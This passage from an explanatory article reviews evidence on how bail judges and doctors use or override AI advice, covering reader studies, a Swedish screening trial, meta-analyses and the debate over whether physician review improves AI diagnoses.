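If imposing unnecessary bail is as bad as failing to impose necessary bail, a judge should impose bail when the defendant's risk is above 50%. A judge who thinks unnecessary bail is four times as bad as the other error should impose it only above 80%, and one who thinks it is a quarter as bad should impose it above 20%. These two judges would treat a defendant with a 30% risk differently even if both accepted the program's prediction. In the Dane County data, treating unnecessary bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as the other error gave no clear grounds for preferring the score alone to the judge.

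The number of people a court releases can matter more than how well it ranks them by risk. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the program at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year and save about $2.8 million. They estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, a gain worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, because the people the judges detained were on average less risky than those they released. But the number of people who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more would be free.

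The law also limits what judges may consider. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to score them on how well they predict it. Under Wisconsin law, the Dane County judge also had to consider ties to the community. At sentencing, judges may also weigh punishment and deterrence, so a sentence that departs from a risk score may not reflect a different prediction of risk.

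Some reasons for keeping a human judge have little to do with accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists the moral value of treating each defendant as an individual and the greater legitimacy of a human decision. It also mentions errors in the data and unusual facts that a general rule can't cover.

The freedom to reject AI advice also allows judges to treat people unequally. According to studies cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, by contrast, judges spared many young people the longer sentences that following a sentencing tool would have produced.

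Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation for leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation. Counting every accepted recommendation as agreement with the prediction could therefore overstate how often judges agree with it.

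## Doctors who revise a diagnosis after seeing AI advice

Researchers can usually check whether a doctor's diagnosis was right, which they can't do for a judge's decision to detain a defendant. In reader studies, doctors diagnose the same stored images or records with and without AI advice, and researchers count how many diagnoses changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Like the judges, the doctors in the studies below could override the advice but could not correct the model.

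### Repaired and spoiled answers

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten residents to diagnose 100 eardrum images. Each image showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images in a new order, with an AI's diagnosis beside each one. The AI gave no reasons or confidence score.

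Across 1,300 pairs of assessments, made before and after seeing the AI's advice, the doctors corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, while the AI alone scored 95%.

The AI probably caused few of the 46 changes from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. In 33 of them, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's correct one, and the doctor changed it anyway. Doctors who look at the same image months apart don't always reach the same diagnosis, so some of the 384 changes from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one may also have been unrelated to the AI.

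When their first answer differed from the AI's, the doctors accepted its advice 395 times and rejected it 104 times. They were right in only 33 (31.7%) of the cases where they rejected it, while the published counts imply that accepting it would have been right in at least 64. Because the AI was wrong on only five of the 100 images, deferring to it more often improved accuracy. Without help, the professors were 14 percentage points more accurate than the senior residents. But the residents accepted the AI's advice in 84% of disagreements and reached 93.8% accuracy, while the professors accepted it in 66% and reached 89.7%.

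The test favoured the AI. The same two ear specialists had labelled the training and test images, so a professor who drew the line between healthy and diseased differently from them was marked wrong. The researchers had also discarded every image on which the two specialists disagreed, which removed many hard cases.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 written questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered each question, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up passages in guidelines and a textbook and gives them to a language model. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

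The gain was smaller in a study of hoarse patients. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) had 32 clinicians listen to voice recordings and sort each patient into one of seven categories, such as benign growths or possible cancer. One to two weeks later, the clinicians reviewed their answers with a card showing the model's category and rationale. They corrected 99 errors but changed 43 correct answers to wrong ones.

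Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) tested 22 endoscopists on spotting early cancers and precancerous changes on video. With AI, the endoscopists corrected 91 wrong answers and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones. In 16% of assessments, they gave a wrong answer even though the AI's was right.

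The table compares the four studies. Its figures for AI alone come from the published counts and give more weight to cases that more doctors assessed.

| Study | Assessments | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Repaired | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear images (Yi and colleagues) | 1,300 | 64.1% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 384 | 46 |
| Skin questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 110 | 23 |
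| Voice recordings (Hou and colleagues) | 800 | 49.8% | 56.8% | 67.0% | 99 | 43 |
| Barrett's videos (Roser and colleagues) | 1,034 | 68.7% | 74.5% | 85.1% | 91 | 31 |

In every study, doctors who saw AI advice changed wrong diagnoses to correct ones more than twice as often as they changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones, but the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors who used it.

In the first three studies, every doctor worked without AI first, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look. Roser and colleagues also ran the rounds in the opposite order. When the endoscopists no longer had the AI in the second round, their confidence fell but their accuracy did not, perhaps because they remembered its answers.

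### When the advice is wrong

In the voice study, clinicians' accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Hou and colleagues found little sign that clinicians could tell good advice from bad. When a clinician and the model disagreed, the clinician adopted the model's category 39% of the time if it was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong. Clinicians' average accuracy rose mainly because the model was right more often than not.

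Average accuracy also counts missing a cancer the same as confusing two harmless conditions. The clinicians' detection rate for cancer or precancer rose from 53.9% to 75.0%, while the share of other patients they correctly cleared fell only from 90.6% to 88.1%. A clinic might value the gain in detection more than the seven-point rise in overall accuracy.

Citations made physicians in the skin study more willing to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without a supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

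Those last two groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after learning CORA's answer, so some may have rated them highly because they already found the answer convincing.

In two earlier experiments, researchers deliberately included errors in the AI's advice. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Physicians whose AI made mistakes in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout. In a 2023 American study by Jabbour and colleagues, the accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they received systematically biased predictions. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray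 the model had used did little to help.

### Who gives the first opinion

*From tool to teammate* reports a trial of whether the doctor or the AI should go first. Everett and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to an hour for six written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven doctors, chosen at random, could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the AI and received its analysis. Both groups could discuss the case with the AI before submitting final answers.

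The first group scored 85%. The second group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards, so its gain again includes the effect of considering the case a second time. These percentages are average scores on a 19-point scale, not the share of patients correctly diagnosed. The scale gives credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps.

The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither group of doctors scored significantly higher or lower, but the AI's score is based on only 30 responses to the six cases, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

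The trial doesn't settle whether the doctor or the AI should go first. The overall difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. That result was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

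One possible reason is that the AI gave a more independent opinion when it went first. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it went first and 48% of the time when it had already received the doctor's list.

The second group of doctors answered first without the AI. After they consulted it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Such changes can't be counted for the group that used the AI from the start, because those doctors gave no unaided answers.

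Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, pooled data from 52 clinical studies and found a greater benefit when clinicians reviewed the case and the AI's output together than when they first gave an answer without the AI. One reason may be that doctors are reluctant to give up a diagnosis they have already made. But studies of the two approaches also differ in their diseases, doctors and software, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

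### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest test in routine care randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, comparing interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

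Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The rest, called interval cancers, were found between screenings. They were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This trial is much stronger evidence about practice than any reader study, because the radiologists were screening real women and the researchers followed up the cancers they missed. But it doesn't show how much the radiologists' corrections contributed. The AI changed both which women got a second reader and what the radiologists saw on the screen. The trial did not compare each radiologist's opinion before and after seeing the marks, so it can't show how often the marks led radiologists to correct an error or abandon a correct reading. It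 also had no group in which the software decided alone, so the totals don't show whether the radiologists dismissed many of its false alarms or rejected some of the cancers it found.

### Better than doctors, or better than either

The largest pooled analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

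Two short formulas show what each result depends on. Let W be the number of cases where the AI is right and the doctor's first answer is wrong, and L the number where only the doctor is right. Let a be the share of the W cases in which the doctor accepts the right advice, and k the share of the L cases in which the doctor keeps the right answer. If nothing else changes, then:

gain over the doctor alone = aW − (1 − k)L

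gain over the AI alone = kL − (1 − a)W

In the voice study, W was 240 and L was 102. The clinicians accepted the model's right answer in 94 of the 240 cases and switched to its wrong answer in 24 of the 102. That gives a gain over the clinicians alone of 94 − 24 = 70 answers. Compared with the model alone, they kept 78 right answers and turned down 146, a loss of 68. (Other changes of mind cost a further 14 answers, which is why the actual gain over the clinicians alone was 56.)

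A more accurate AI makes it easier for doctors who see its advice to outperform doctors working alone, but harder for them to outperform the AI, because there are more cases where only the AI is right (W) and fewer where only the doctor is right (L). In the ear study, W was about 445 and L about 45. Even if the doctors had never given up a right answer, they would have had to accept about 90% of the AI's correct suggestions in the W cases to match its accuracy, and they accepted about 85%.

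The formulas also show how much clinicians could have improved. In the voice study, the clinician, the model or both were right in 638 of the 800 assessments. A clinician who always knew which to believe would have scored 80%, compared with the model's 67%.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (effect size g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment they cite, the AI scored 73% both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, but they spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and only 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

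The experiments varied so much that neither average predicts what a particular hospital would find. They also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current generation of AI.

Meta-analyses of language models in medicine mostly address the easier question of whether physicians do better with a model than without one. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect size (g) of 0.20 in favor of those using a model. Assuming a bell curve as before, the average assisted physician scored higher than about 58% of unassisted ones.

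Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew more cautious conclusions in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. Only two of their ten studies had comparable figures for accuracy, and the pooled result was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain. Scores for diagnosis and management, also from two studies, rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points, but the range they predicted for a new study was −32 to +41 points. Doctors using AI did not always outperform the AI alone.

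Some of this disagreement arises because the studies use different measures. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Participants in these experiments rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. This preprint, posted in December 2025 and since revised, found that a typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

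The combination scored slightly above the better of the two with such feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly below it without feedback (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may persuade people whether or not it is sound, and feedback lets them find out which kinds to trust.

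None of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons involved both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

Doctors often find out late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right. A hospital could use its correction log to send each doctor a monthly list of the cases in which she and the AI disagreed, along with the later diagnoses.

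### The dispute over doctors' review

In August 2026, *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, published an essay arguing that when an AI is more accurate than doctors, having a doctor check its work probably makes the result worse. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* reproduces the opening, in which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians or physician-AI teams. Their claim covers mental tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing tests, but not physical procedures.

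Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla rely on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about stronger AI, and on the 52 clinical studies that Liu and colleagues analyzed. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they blame doctors' tendency to override AI advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and say that doctors who depend on AI may lose skill. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

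The reader studies support part of this argument. In all four studies in the table, doctors rejected the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones. Training that makes doctors more sceptical could therefore reduce accuracy further, unless it also helps them recognise which recommendations are wrong.

Much of the essay's other evidence doesn't test how doctors review AI advice. Two of the studies it cites compare AI alone with doctors alone. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of those cases. In the other, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they would normally have.

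Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, agrees with the essay's main premise for cases in which somebody has already assembled the facts. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he objects that the essay neglects what else physicians contribute and how much patients value it. He also cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed far less accurately when laypeople described the problem than when it received a written case.

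Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in the same post that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms from a script, and that a real patient would not reduce "the worst headache of my life" to "a bad headache". They cite Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned each patient online before a physician saw them. The physicians could read the AI's recommendations, but their own treatment recommendations were worse than the AI's.

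That study is better evidence for their position than the reader studies, because the physicians could gather their own information. But physicians who had access to the advice may not have read it, and rating a recommendation doesn't show what happened to the patient. Ranji makes the second objection more generally in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

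Reader studies also leave out information that a doctor may have and the model lacks, such as an earlier X-ray, which is one of the main reasons for having a doctor review a prediction. In the ear and voice studies, the doctors received the same images or recordings as the model and little or nothing else. A hospital whose doctors often have extra information should expect their review to help more than these studies suggest. Extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions, though, and the bail judges reacted to facts that predicted little.

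A model's advantage can also shrink. The voice model was right for 72% of patients in its first test and 67% of later patients at the same clinic, though the drop could be due to chance. It might do worse than the doctors at another hospital with different microphones and patients, and their review would then be more likely to help.

Hospitals can check only some cases. The Swedish trial, for example, used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did slightly better on average than either alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

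Other defenders of physician review appeal to responsibility as well as accuracy. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome are clinicians' responsibilities, however accurate AI becomes. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, also insists that physicians stay in the loop.

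These arguments don't show that a doctor's review makes a diagnosis more accurate. A doctor could remain responsible for treatment and still adopt the AI's diagnosis unless she had specific evidence against it. No large trial has yet compared patients' health under that rule, under ordinary review and under AI alone. Such a trial would be hard to run because payment, regulation and liability rules are still based on a human supervising the AI, as epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, points out.
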